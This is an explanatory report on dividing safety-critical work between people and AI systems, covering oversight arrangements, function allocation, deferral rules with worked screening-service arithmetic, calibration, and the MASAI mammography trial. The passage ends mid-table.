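# Dividing work between people and AI systems in safety-assured deployments

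## What it means to share assured work between people and AI

Organisations that use AI where errors do serious harm must decide how to divide the work between people and AI, and what evidence would justify confidence in the result. The evidence they need depends on that division. The same AI model can advise a person who makes the decision, act under a person's supervision, or act alone, and proof that one arrangement is safe may be of little use in judging another. Suppose that software for reading X-rays misses one tumour in ten. If a radiologist also reads every image, the safety of the service depends on how many of the missed tumours the radiologist finds. If nobody else reads the images, safety depends mainly on the software's own error rate, and one in ten patients with a tumour is wrongly given a clear result.

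The same point holds for cars. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a single vehicle with several features: cruise control and highway assistance that a driver must supervise, a traffic-jam feature that drives by itself but may require the driver to take over, and a parking feature that needs no driver. These features can share much of the same hardware and software. Unlike a safety argument for the cruise control, one for the parking feature cannot rely on an attentive driver.

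### Four ways to divide the work

With a *human in the loop*, the AI's output takes effect only after a person acts on it. In breast screening, for example, software marks likely abnormalities on a mammogram, and a radiologist then studies the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend further tests. With a *human on the loop*, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a warehouse, for example, robots may navigate and pick items on their own while an operator watches camera feeds and steps in when something looks wrong.

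*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. Its examples are a radiologist reading a mammogram and an operator overseeing warehouse robots. The practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. No recommendation comes out if the radiologist never looks at the mammogram, whereas the robots keep working if the operator falls asleep.

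Official usage does not always follow this distinction. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Union's expert group on AI define human in the loop as "the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The warehouse operator has that capability, so a system could meet the definition without anyone ever approving anything. Usage varies partly because the phrase has several origins. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person must prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. Someone who uses an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps of a task by itself,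 may now have all three roles at once.

In *human-assisted operation*, the AI does most of the work and calls on a person for the cases or steps it cannot handle. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed, but the car still does the driving. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses a similar arrangement. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents were on duty at any one time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles, which is far too few to watch each car. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) quotes the company as saying that these staff "do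 not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". However, a special team in the United States can move a car that has stopped after a crash or other incident.

SAE International and Senator Markey's office disagree about how far safety depends on such helpers. SAE International treats remote assistance as a means of continuing the trip, since a car of this kind can reach a safe stop without help. Senator Markey's office, in its *Remote Assistance Investigation Report* (2026), describes remote staff as important to safe operation and concludes that remote assistance needs far stricter safeguards when nobody is behind the wheel than when the car has a human backup. The senator's office has a point even under SAE International's definition, because an assistant who mistakes a solid object for an empty bag can send the car into it. The assurer therefore needs evidence about the quality of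 the advice as well as about the driving.

In *fully autonomous operation*, the AI decides and acts within set limits, and safety does not depend on a person watching each decision. IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, was the first device with United States marketing authorisation to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image. Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy* explains that a doctor uploads the photographs and, if their quality is good enough, the software returns a result of either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months. According to Digital Diagnostics' *FDA permits marketing of LumineticsCore*, the program's maker now sells it as LumineticsCore for use during routine primary care visits.

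SAE International avoids the word "autonomous" because, it argues, even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands, and so do not govern themselves. This report therefore uses "fully autonomous" only to mean that a system is safe without anyone watching each decision. People may still set its limits beforehand or audit its results afterwards.

Baum and Laux count both of those activities as forms of being on the loop, because they let a person change how the system behaves next. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for instance, tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI and give feedback on its answers. Such review can improve later answers, but it comes too late for a student who has already read a wrong one. If people review decisions only after they take effect, the argument that each decision is safe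 has to rest on the AI, much as it does in fully autonomous operation.

An assurer can also learn little from someone's official role about how well they fill it. Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision but does so without judgement is in the loop yet oversees nothing. A watchful person on the loop may protect the public better.

### Why one label covers several choices

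The practice of describing automation with a single number goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles that search for and recover objects. Its scale has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.

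Moving from level 5 to level 6 is a single step on the scale, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change in kind, because the action no longer needs a person's approval and the person can only stop it. If the person is away from the desk, nothing happens at level 5, but the action goes through at level 6.

Sheridan was uneasy about the scale's success, and remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, repeats the remark in a 2020 paper that the STS Roundtable hosts. He objects that a single scale fits only situations where more automation must mean less human control. It also invites readers to think of full automation as the goal.

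A more useful description came from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Divided in this way, the four cases look like this:

| Case | Gathering information | Analysing it | Deciding | Acting |
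|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening, human in the loop | People take the image | AI marks the image, radiologist reads it | Radiologist | People arrange further tests |
| Warehouse robots, human on the loop | Robots | Robots | Robots, unless the operator overrides | Robots, unless the operator intervenes |
| Driverless taxi, human-assisted | Car | Car, with a person's help on some objects | Car, with a person's advice when it is stuck | Car |
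| Eye screening, fully autonomous | People take and upload the photographs | AI | AI | Doctor and patient |

The eye-screening device is called "fully autonomous" based only on the middle two functions. People take the photographs and act on the result. The driverless taxi automates more of its job, even though it sometimes needs human help. Someone who knew only the labels would probably guess the reverse, and might overlook the photographs as a source of error. Engineers have several methods for assigning functions to people and machines, all of which require dividing the job into functions first.

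One person can also hold different roles in the same system. Baum and Laux imagine a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. The driver cannot influence emergency braking as it happens, but might be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance. Calling the whole car "human in the loop" because of the lane changes would be badly misleading about the emergency braking.

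Driving has its own scale of automation, which SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the driver supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself, within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. SAE International says that each level expresses what the manufacturer intends, and that the levels are not a ranking. So a Level 4 feature remains Level 4 during road tests in which a test driver supervises it. A good record in such tests may be partly due to the test driver, which matters when someone offers the results as evidence.

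### What assurance adds

*Assurance* is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), from the British government's defence research laboratory, Dstl, stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. Dstl divides the evidence broadly into evidence about how people built the system and evidence about the finished product, chiefly test results. Assurers should also try to make the system fail. Dstl suggests that if they find no evidence against it, they have probably not looked hard enough.

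More assurance takes more evidence and costs more money, so not every system can or should get the same amount. An *assurance level* is a grade that sets how much evidence and rigour a system needs, usually by the harm its failure could do. Dstl ties the need for assurance to risk, which combines the likelihood of a failure with its consequences, and to exposure, which grows with the number of systems in use and the time they run. Transatlantic airliners need a great deal of assurance on both counts, while a handful of low-risk machines in brief use may need much less. (The levels that aviation regulators apply to AI are a separate matter, since they describe the role the AI plays beside people.)

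Any safety claim holds only under certain conditions. A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. SAE International's examples include a vehicle that may drive only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. For the eye-screening program, one such condition is image quality, which the software checks before giving a result.

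An *assurance case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI in robots and other physical machines, recommends that the case's main claim identify the model version, the operating domain and the authority structure, meaning who may decide or overrule what. It follows that a hospital that stops having a radiologist check its software's output has changed the claim it must defend, even if the software is the same. Evidence that relied on the radiologist no longer counts, though some of the other evidence still will.

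### A screening service in numbers

An invented screening service makes the consequences easier to see. All its figures are illustrative. The service reads 100,000 scans a year, of which 1,000 show disease, and its AI sorts them as follows:

| | Diseased | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| AI clears the scan | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

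The AI finds 90 percent of diseased scans (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95 percent of healthy ones (its specificity). Because disease is rare, only about 15 percent of flagged scans show disease. Among cleared scans, roughly one in 940 does. The number of missed cases also depends on exposure. In a trial of 1,000 scans with the same mix, the AI would miss one diseased scan on average, and over a full year of service it misses 100.

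The effect of these errors on patients depends on how the radiologist and the AI share the work. If a radiologist reads all 100,000 scans with the AI's marks in view and makes every decision, the table describes only the AI's advice. The number of patients harmed then depends on how often the radiologist corrects that advice and how often it misleads a radiologist who would otherwise have been right.

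The service could instead let the AI clear scans by itself and give the radiologist only the 5,850 it flags. That would cut the radiologist's reading by 94 percent. The radiologist could still dismiss false alarms, but would never see the 100 diseased scans the AI had cleared. "Human in the loop" would accurately describe only the handling of the flagged scans.

If the AI issued every result alone, 4,950 healthy people would receive a recall letter each year, and 100 people with disease would receive an all-clear.

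## Break the work into functions and assign each one

Dividing the screening service's work is an example of *function allocation*, which means deciding which functions of a job go to people, which to machines, and which to both. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) begin *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role...* by asking whether safety requires complete automation and whether engineers can achieve it. The answer to both is rarely yes, so people and machines have to share most jobs.

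### Fitts's list and the objections to it

The first method was a list of what people and machines each do better, which the psychologist Paul Fitts set out in a 1951 report on air traffic control. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who uses the list gives each function to whichever side does it better.

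Some entries on the list are out of date. An engineer who followed it would assign scan reading to radiologists, because perceiving patterns of light is in the human column. Dickerson and colleagues observe that machines now rival or exceed people at some tasks that once seemed uniquely human. Updating the entries would not answer the main objections, which apply to any such list.

Jordan, writing in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1963, objected that people and machines are complementary and should not be compared. A comparison needs common measures, such as speed or error rate, and these suit machines. Once engineers can specify a function that precisely, they can usually build a machine to do it, so the person tends to compare poorly. The comparison also leaves out contributions that are hard to specify, such as a radiologist's suspicion that an odd shadow is an old scar.

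Bainbridge (1983) objected in *Ironies of Automation* that designers leave the operator with whatever they cannot automate, "an arbitrary collection of tasks", and may give little thought to supporting those tasks. The remaining tasks are monitoring the automation and, when it fails, taking over or calling someone more experienced. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's conclusion that taking away the easy parts of a task can make the difficult parts harder. An operator who no longer does the routine work gets little practice for emergencies. Monitoring also takes skill, because an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for (*The ironies of human factors*, 2025). Fitts had already seen part of this problem and, according to Feigh and Pritchett (2014) in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, suggested that "machines should monitor men".

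In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that a machine can't replace a person like for like, because automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Suppose two radiologists used to read every scan in the screening service and discuss their disagreements. If the AI replaces one of them, each scan still gets two readings, but the discussions stop and newer staff lose a way to learn. The remaining radiologist also has to learn when the software tends to be wrong. Dekker and Woods think designers should ask how to make people and machines work well together.

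Capability still matters despite these objections, because a function has to go to a person or system that can perform it. But comparing the strengths of people and AI systems settles only part of the allocation.

### The procedure, step by step

Feigh and Pritchett set five requirements for allocating functions. Each person or machine must be able to perform every function it is assigned, and to perform them all together. The team must be able to manage the coordination that the split creates. The allocation must suit the way the work changes from moment to moment. Designers must also choose the allocation deliberately and early, because redesigning the technology after it is built may cost so much that the organisation tries to fix the problem with procedures and training instead. A procedure that meets these requirements has seven steps.

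The first step is to describe the work as people actually do it. Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, an article from a safety consultancy, describes intensive-care nurses who sometimes gave urgent medication without a prescription when no doctor was available. This broke hospital rules, but when the nurse was experienced and the drug low-risk, waiting could be more dangerous. An AI prescribing system that enforced the written rules might have blocked the treatment. The researchers considered letting nurses record such doses for immediate review by a doctor, but the nurses said managers would stop the practice if they learned of it. Designers who rely on official procedures, or who interview staff in front of their managers, are likely to miss such practices.

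Next, the designers split the job into functions small enough to assign separately. "Reading scans" is too broad, because it includes checking the image quality, finding abnormalities, comparing them with earlier images and deciding whether to recall the patient. The designers also mark the decision points. *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Waterson, Baber and colleagues, 2025) defines these as the places where a person or machine has a choice of action.

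Designers then rule out assignments that cannot work or that the law forbids. Usability BoK, an online handbook for designers, calls the resulting assignments mandatory. For example, no driver can react fast enough to take over emergency braking, and image-reading software cannot position a patient. Feigh and Pritchett warn that designers often hold machines to a lower standard than colleagues, asking only whether the machine can carry out the function in the conditions they expect.

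For the remaining functions, comparing the strengths of people and AI is a reasonable start. The danger is leftover allocation, Feigh and Pritchett's term for designers automating everything they can and leaving people the rest. Standard conditions are the easiest to automate, so people get the unusual ones, often with little support. Some functions need neither a person nor an AI. In one reactor emergency that Dickerson and colleagues describe, cooling water circulates naturally, so nobody has to control the flow.

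Most of the 123 publications in their review favour moderate automation, at levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Only level 5 requires a person's approval, so this advice leaves open whether a person must approve the system's actions, which is a large question for an assurer. Nearly all the publications that discuss who should make decisions also favour leaving them to people, largely on the grounds that machines lacked judgement. Designers need to check whether that claim about capability holds for the system they have.

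The fifth step is to add the coordination work. Human Reliability gives the example of a three-step task in which an operator checks a reading and adjusts a valve, and a supervisor approves the change. With an AI, the task has seven steps, including an alert, a review of the AI's recommendation and a check of its log. Coordination work can also be easy to miss in a written plan. Feigh and Pritchett describe a pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic system controls the throttle. Pitch and speed affect each other, so the pilot has to correct the pitch when the system changes the speed.

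The designers must also mark who is responsible for each decision. Waterson and colleagues propose *responsibility points*, where people or machines identify the consequences of their decisions. Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026), in *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, add that nobody can assign responsibility to the AI itself, so human oversight creates new tasks. For instance, if an AI schedules road maintenance, highway engineers might need a new role confirming its schedule.

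The person responsible for an AI's work needs to be able to judge it. Without that ability, the person is in what Feigh and Pritchett describe as a double bind, where the machine has authority to act but the person answers for the outcome. Someone who cannot tell whether the machine is right has to guess whether to trust it, and others then treat a wrong guess as human error. The allocation caused that error, so the designers should give the person the time and information to judge, or make someone else responsible, such as the manager who approved the AI for use.

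The last step is to check whether everything one person has to do makes a workable job. In *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role*, Zinsli, Kalt and colleagues (2026) do this by analysing the existing task, then designing the human role, and only then designing the interface, because a good interface cannot fix a role that nobody could perform.

One example is an invented company that prepares quotations for heating and ventilation systems. For each subtask, the designers list AI functions that would support the person and functions that would replace the person, and write down what the person would then do. They grade the result as low, medium or high on two criteria. For knowledge, they ask how regularly people would still use what they know. For learning, they ask whether people would gain experience, reflect on it and try out improvements.

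If an AI analysed project data and wrote the requirements for a system, engineers would have to validate the requirements without the background they used to gain from the analysis, and would lose knowledge they need to design the system. Zinsli and colleagues therefore leave the analysis entirely to people. In the design subtask, the engineer proposes options and the AI supplies evidence for and against each.

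The company wanted AI partly because its staff could not get through the volume of old quotations, but the final design gives them no AI help with analysing past projects. Because the company is fictional, the example cannot show whether the quotations would improve. Even so, the method makes designers write down the human job and grade it while they can still change it.

### The screening service, function by function

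Suppose again that two radiologists used to read every scan. The procedure might lead the service to this allocation, in which a radiographer is the person who takes the images:

| Function | Who does it | Why | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the image | Radiographer | Someone must position the patient | Radiographer |
| Match the image to the patient's record | Ordinary software | A fixed rule is enough | Screening manager |
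| Check image quality | AI, with the radiographer retaking poor images | The check is quick enough to finish before the patient leaves | Radiographer |
| First reading | Radiologist, before seeing the AI's result | Keeps the skill in use and gives an independent opinion | That radiologist |
| Second reading | AI | Applies one threshold to every scan | Clinical director, who approved the AI |
| Compare the readings | Ordinary software | New coordination work that needs no judgement | Screening manager |
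| Settle disagreements | Another radiologist | Needs both readings and the patient's history | That other radiologist |
| Set the AI's threshold, or suspend the AI | Clinical director | Trades missed disease against false alarms | Clinical director |
| Trace missed cases | Screening manager | Shows the others what followed from their decisions | Clinical director |

If the AI clears a diseased scan, the patient now gets an all-clear only if a radiologist clears it too, either at the first reading or when settling a disagreement. The allocation also cuts radiologists' readings from 200,000 a year to 100,000, but some of the time saved goes to settling disagreements. The AI wrongly flags 4,950 healthy scans a year, and a good first reader will clear most of them. The radiologist who settles disagreements could therefore face nearly 20 of these cases on each of 250 working days, plus any scans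 that the first reader flagged and the AI cleared. If nobody has time for these cases, the allocation fails even though each assignment looks sensible on its own.

### A bad allocation and how it shows

Suppose a manager sees how much time radiologists spend on healthy scans and has the AI read every scan first. A radiologist examines the 5,850 scans it flags and approves the 94,150 it clears in daily batches, each in a half-hour slot, so every result still nominally has a human in the loop.

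Each batch contains about 377 scans, which leaves the radiologist less than five seconds per scan. On average, a diseased scan appears in the batches only once every two and a half working days. The radiologist is responsible for every all-clear but has no time to judge any of them. Simple arithmetic would be enough to find this problem before the service opened.

If nobody did the arithmetic, the fault would show up later in the service's records. Approvals would come seconds apart, or all at once. A reviewer who caught every missed case would overturn about 100 of the AI's all-clears a year, or two a week. Months without an overturned all-clear would suggest that the review was not working, unless the AI had become much more accurate. The manager might take the same record as proof that the AI was excellent. They could find out which explanation was right only by measuring the radiologist's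 catch rate directly, or by seeing whether patients later returned with symptoms.

### Trying out an allocation before building it

Some faults depend on timing, which makes them harder to find by arithmetic. Feigh and Pritchett note that automation usually lowers a flight crew's average workload but can create sudden peaks. When an air traffic controller changes the route, the crew may have to reprogram the automation while answering the controller and looking for new charts. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014) therefore combine analysis on paper with computer simulations of the work as it unfolds in *Modeling human-automation function allocation*. Their companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, provides measures for eight issues, including workload and the stability of the work environment.

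Simulation has become cheaper. Dickerson and colleagues describe Rancor, a simplified nuclear control room where people without expert training can try out different allocations. The simplification works because the tasks call mainly for practised skills and rule-following. Results from Rancor may therefore reveal little about unfamiliar emergencies, where operators must work out what is happening. Quantitative methods are still in the minority. About 39 percent of the publications in the review used purely qualitative methods, 24 percent used quantitative methods and 27 percent used both.

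Dickerson and colleagues propose language models as a subject for future work on allocation. So far, the models' uses have been rather different. The review *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2025) covers models that plan tasks for several robots, assign roles to software agents, and let video-game players assign tasks in ordinary language. These models mainly infer what users intend and plan how to cooperate with them. Success at these tasks is weak evidence that a language model could safely divide duties in a hospital or control room.

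### Fixed and shifting allocations

All the allocations described so far are fixed during operation. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) contrasts this static approach with dynamic allocation, in which functions move between person and machine according to the situation and, above all, the operator's mental load. In an assembly task that Dickerson and colleagues describe, software tracks a worker's speed and errors. If the worker slows down or makes too many mistakes, a robot takes on more tasks until the worker recovers. A system can also give work back to an operator who has too little to do, which keeps the operator's skills in use.

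Of the 123 publications in the review, 111 discussed how to keep people in the loop, and all 111 favoured dynamic allocation. This count does not show how large the benefit is. Dickerson's slides about the review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About Advanced Forms...*, list medical research among the exclusions, so the finding applies to hospitals only by analogy.

Shifting functions between people and machines also has drawbacks. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* raises the problem of deciding whether the person or the machine has authority and responsibility. Feigh and Pritchett add that each change makes the work less predictable for the people doing it. Most publications in the review would let the person trigger the change, partly to avoid surprises, but an overloaded operator may be too busy to notice that it is time to hand something over. *Incorporating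 a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (Baber, Waterson and colleagues, 2024) makes the change depend on trust in an agent's capability and predictability, so someone also has to keep that trust accurate.

The assurer needs separate evidence for every allocation the system can adopt and for every switch between allocations. Three allocations allow six switches, counting each direction separately. Dickerson and colleagues report that the US nuclear regulator's existing guidance covers some of this, such as monitoring and failure detection, but does not adequately cover what should trigger a switch or how operators' roles change with it.

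The screening service has little need to shift work from minute to minute, because most scans can wait a day. A simple rule might be enough. If the share of scans that the AI flags moved outside its usual range, two radiologists would read every scan until the clinical director restored the AI. That fallback would require about 400 extra readings every working day, and the service may no longer employ the radiologists to do them.

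## Decide which cases go to the AI, to a person, or to both

Function allocation determines who does each job, but cases within a job can need different handling. A screening service may want two radiologists for a suspicious scan and might need none for an obviously healthy one. A routing rule sends each case to the AI, a person or both.

### Five routing patterns

| Pattern | What people judge | When it suits | Main weakness |
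|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, a person decides | Every case, with the AI's output in view | People have time for each case and know things the AI does not | The advice can sway the person |
| A person judges first, the AI checks | Every case, before seeing the AI's output | An independent second opinion matters more than saving time | Someone has to settle the disagreements |
| AI sorts cases by risk | Every case, with more people on the risky ones | Most cases are harmless and staff are scarce | A dangerous case with a low score gets the lighter check |
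| AI decides confident cases and defers the rest | Only the deferred cases | The AI's confidence is a good guide to its errors | Nobody sees a confident mistake |
| AI acts, people audit a sample | Some cases, afterwards | Errors are cheap or easy to reverse | The audit comes too late for the people affected |

An AI system can advise a radiologist or check the radiologist's work using the same software and staff. The only difference is who reads the scan first. In the invented screening service, the radiologist does, which keeps the two opinions independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so a low AI score could not lead either of them to dismiss a tumour. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist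 had flagged it.

Online platforms often let the AI decide the cases it is confident about. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the example of Facebook, where an algorithm filters out content that is easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screen the rest.

Auditing a sample works poorly when errors are rare and serious. Suppose the invented screening service let its AI clear 94,150 scans a year, 100 of them diseased, and a radiologist later reread 1,000 at random. The sample would contain one missed case on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none. Rereading the scans the AI only just cleared would probably find more errors, but would not give the error rate for all cleared scans.

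### The deferral rule

*Deferral* means passing a case from the AI to a person because the person should handle it better. Let *a* be the AI's chance of error on a case, *h* the person's chance of error, *C* the cost of an error and *t* the cost of the person's time. Leaving the case with the AI costs *aC* on average, and giving it to the person costs *hC* + *t*. The person should therefore take the case when

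*aC* > *hC* + *t*, or equivalently *a* > *h* + *t*/*C*.

Suppose an error costs 1,000 and having a person read a case costs 20, in any currency. If the person errs in 3 percent of cases, a human decision costs 30 in expected errors plus 20 in time, or 50 in total. If the AI has a 4 percent chance of error, its decision has an expected cost of 40, so the case should go to the AI. At 8 percent the expected cost is 80, and the case should go to the person. The two options cost the same when the AI's chance of error is 5 percent.

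The break-even point depends on how much an error costs, and somebody has to choose that figure. If a missed cancer costs 5,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even point drops to 3.4 percent and the person should take the 4 percent case too. If the error is a false alarm costing 100, the point rises to 23 percent, because a reading is expensive compared with the harm it might prevent. In the screening service, the clinical director should choose the figure, since they are already responsible for the AI's threshold.

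The rule also depends on how well the person would do on the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, imagine an AI that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, and a doctor who is even worse at it. If the AI handed the doctor every case it was unsure about, the results would be worse. In the worked example, if the doctor errs in 10 percent of these cases, a human decision costs 120 and the AI should keep a case where its chance of error is 8 percent.

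A similar calculation shows when a second reader is worth the cost. If a second reading cuts the chance of error on a low-risk scan from 3 to 2 percent, it saves 10 and costs 20. If it cuts the chance of error on a high-risk scan from 10 to 5 percent, it saves 50 and still costs 20.

### How software learns when to defer

Nobody knows exactly how likely the AI and the person are to err on a given case, so researchers train software to estimate this from past cases. An older method, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty whenever it hands off a case, no matter who receives it. Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's decision on that case, and called the result *learning to defer*. They proved that the two methods are equivalent if the person does equally well on every case. In their experiments, which simulated biased and inconsistent decision-makers,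 learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both.

Mozannar and Sontag train the model and the routing rule together by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. A model that sorts images into ten categories gets an eleventh output, and training rewards it for choosing that output when the expert was right. The model can then specialise. In one of their illustrations, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, so a simple model does best by learning only the smaller group and leaving the larger one to the expert.

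In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out that a model trained together with its routing rule to specialise in some cases performs worst on those that normally go to people. It would therefore be a poor substitute for them during a staff shortage, so the researchers train the model and the routing rule separately.

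Hospitals often cannot retrain a diagnostic AI, because of regulation or because the manufacturer owns it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes Google's CoDoC, which leaves the AI unchanged and adds a small model that uses only the AI's confidence score to decide when to defer to clinicians. The researchers tuned this deferral model on past cases for which they had the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the confirmed diagnosis. It uses these cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they do better.

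Researchers tested CoDoC on the mammograms of 25,856 British women. Two radiologists had read each woman's scans, and a third had settled any disagreements. When CoDoC deferred some cases to this process, specificity rose from 96.1 to 96.9 percent with no loss of sensitivity, and human readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case.

Deferral did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried CoDoC with five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to identify people who need a tuberculosis test. It reduced false alarms for three of the systems but did not help the two most accurate ones. To see whether better tuning would change this, they trained the deferral model on the test cases, which would normally make the evaluation invalid. Even then, CoDoC barely improved on those two systems working alone, because their confidence scores could not be used to identify the cases that radiologists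 would judge better.

All these results come from replaying old records, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the setting as "hypothetical". The British radiologists had read every scan, easy and hard. With CoDoC in use, they would read mainly the scans it deferred, which might make them perform better or worse.

### Limited staff and several experts

So far, each reading has cost a flat 20. When cases queue, each new referral also delays the cases behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of this congestion to the cost of review and proves that the best policy defers less readily as the queue grows. If congestion adds 40 to the cost in the worked example, a human decision costs 90, and the case with an 8 percent chance of error stays with the AI.

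The AI therefore decides its riskiest cases when staff are busiest. A yearly average error rate would hide this. The assurer needs either the AI's error rate at the longest queue the service allows, or a fixed risk limit above which a case waits for a person, however long the queue.

When several experts share the work, a rule that ignores workload could send every difficult case to the best expert. Alves and colleagues estimate each expert's chance of error on each case, then assign a whole batch of cases at once within everyone's workload limits. In tests on fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by 8.4 percent on average. The method needs only one expert's opinion on each past case, whereas earlier methods needed every expert's.

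A person's accuracy can also change as they tire. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this by letting the person's estimated accuracy vary with the number of cases they have already handled, and it sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) covers services where no one knows in advance who is good at which tasks. Its method learns this during operation while keeping each person's workload within their long-run capacity.

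### How poor calibration breaks the rule

An AI's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. Among cases with a stated error chance of 4 percent, about 4 percent should turn out wrong. If 12 percent are wrong instead, the rule still leaves these cases with the AI because they appear to cost 40 each. They actually cost 120 each, compared with 50 if a person handles them. Over 1,000 such cases, the AI makes 120 errors, while a person would make about 30. If the AI is underconfident, the rule wastes staff time instead.

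Calibration can also be right on average but wrong for particular patients. For example, an AI might err on 1 percent of scans from three-quarters of women and on 13 percent from the remaining quarter, who have dense breast tissue. Its average error rate would be 4 percent. If the AI gives every scan the same score, the rule leaves them all to the AI, although a person should read the scans from women with dense tissue.

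Saketos and colleagues had small language models answer each medical exam question 20 times and used the level of agreement as the confidence score. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79 percent of the time and the smaller one 68 percent. A policy that treated the score as the probability of a correct answer incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as their best learning method. The same policy did reasonably well on mathematics questions, where agreement predicted accuracy better. Leading models are much more capable than the ones in this experiment, but a hospital would still have to check calibration on its own cases. The experiment's simulated experts also never made mistakes, unlike real experts.

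Deferring only some cases to people can leave poor calibration undetected. In Saketos and colleagues' set-up, only deferred cases get a checked answer. If a few lucky results make the AI look accurate at some confidence level, the system stops deferring those cases and may never discover the mistake. Their method therefore starts with a pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy and relaxes it as reviews come in. A service could also have people check a random sample of the cases the AI decided alone, so auditing is useful even where it is too weak to be the main safeguard.

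### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting cases by risk comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a commercial AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were to display only after reading the images themselves.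 Scans that the software failed to process went to standard double reading. Only radiologists could decide to recall a woman for further tests.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, added the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The two reports together give these results:

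| | AI-supported (53,043 women) | Standard double reading (52,872 women) |
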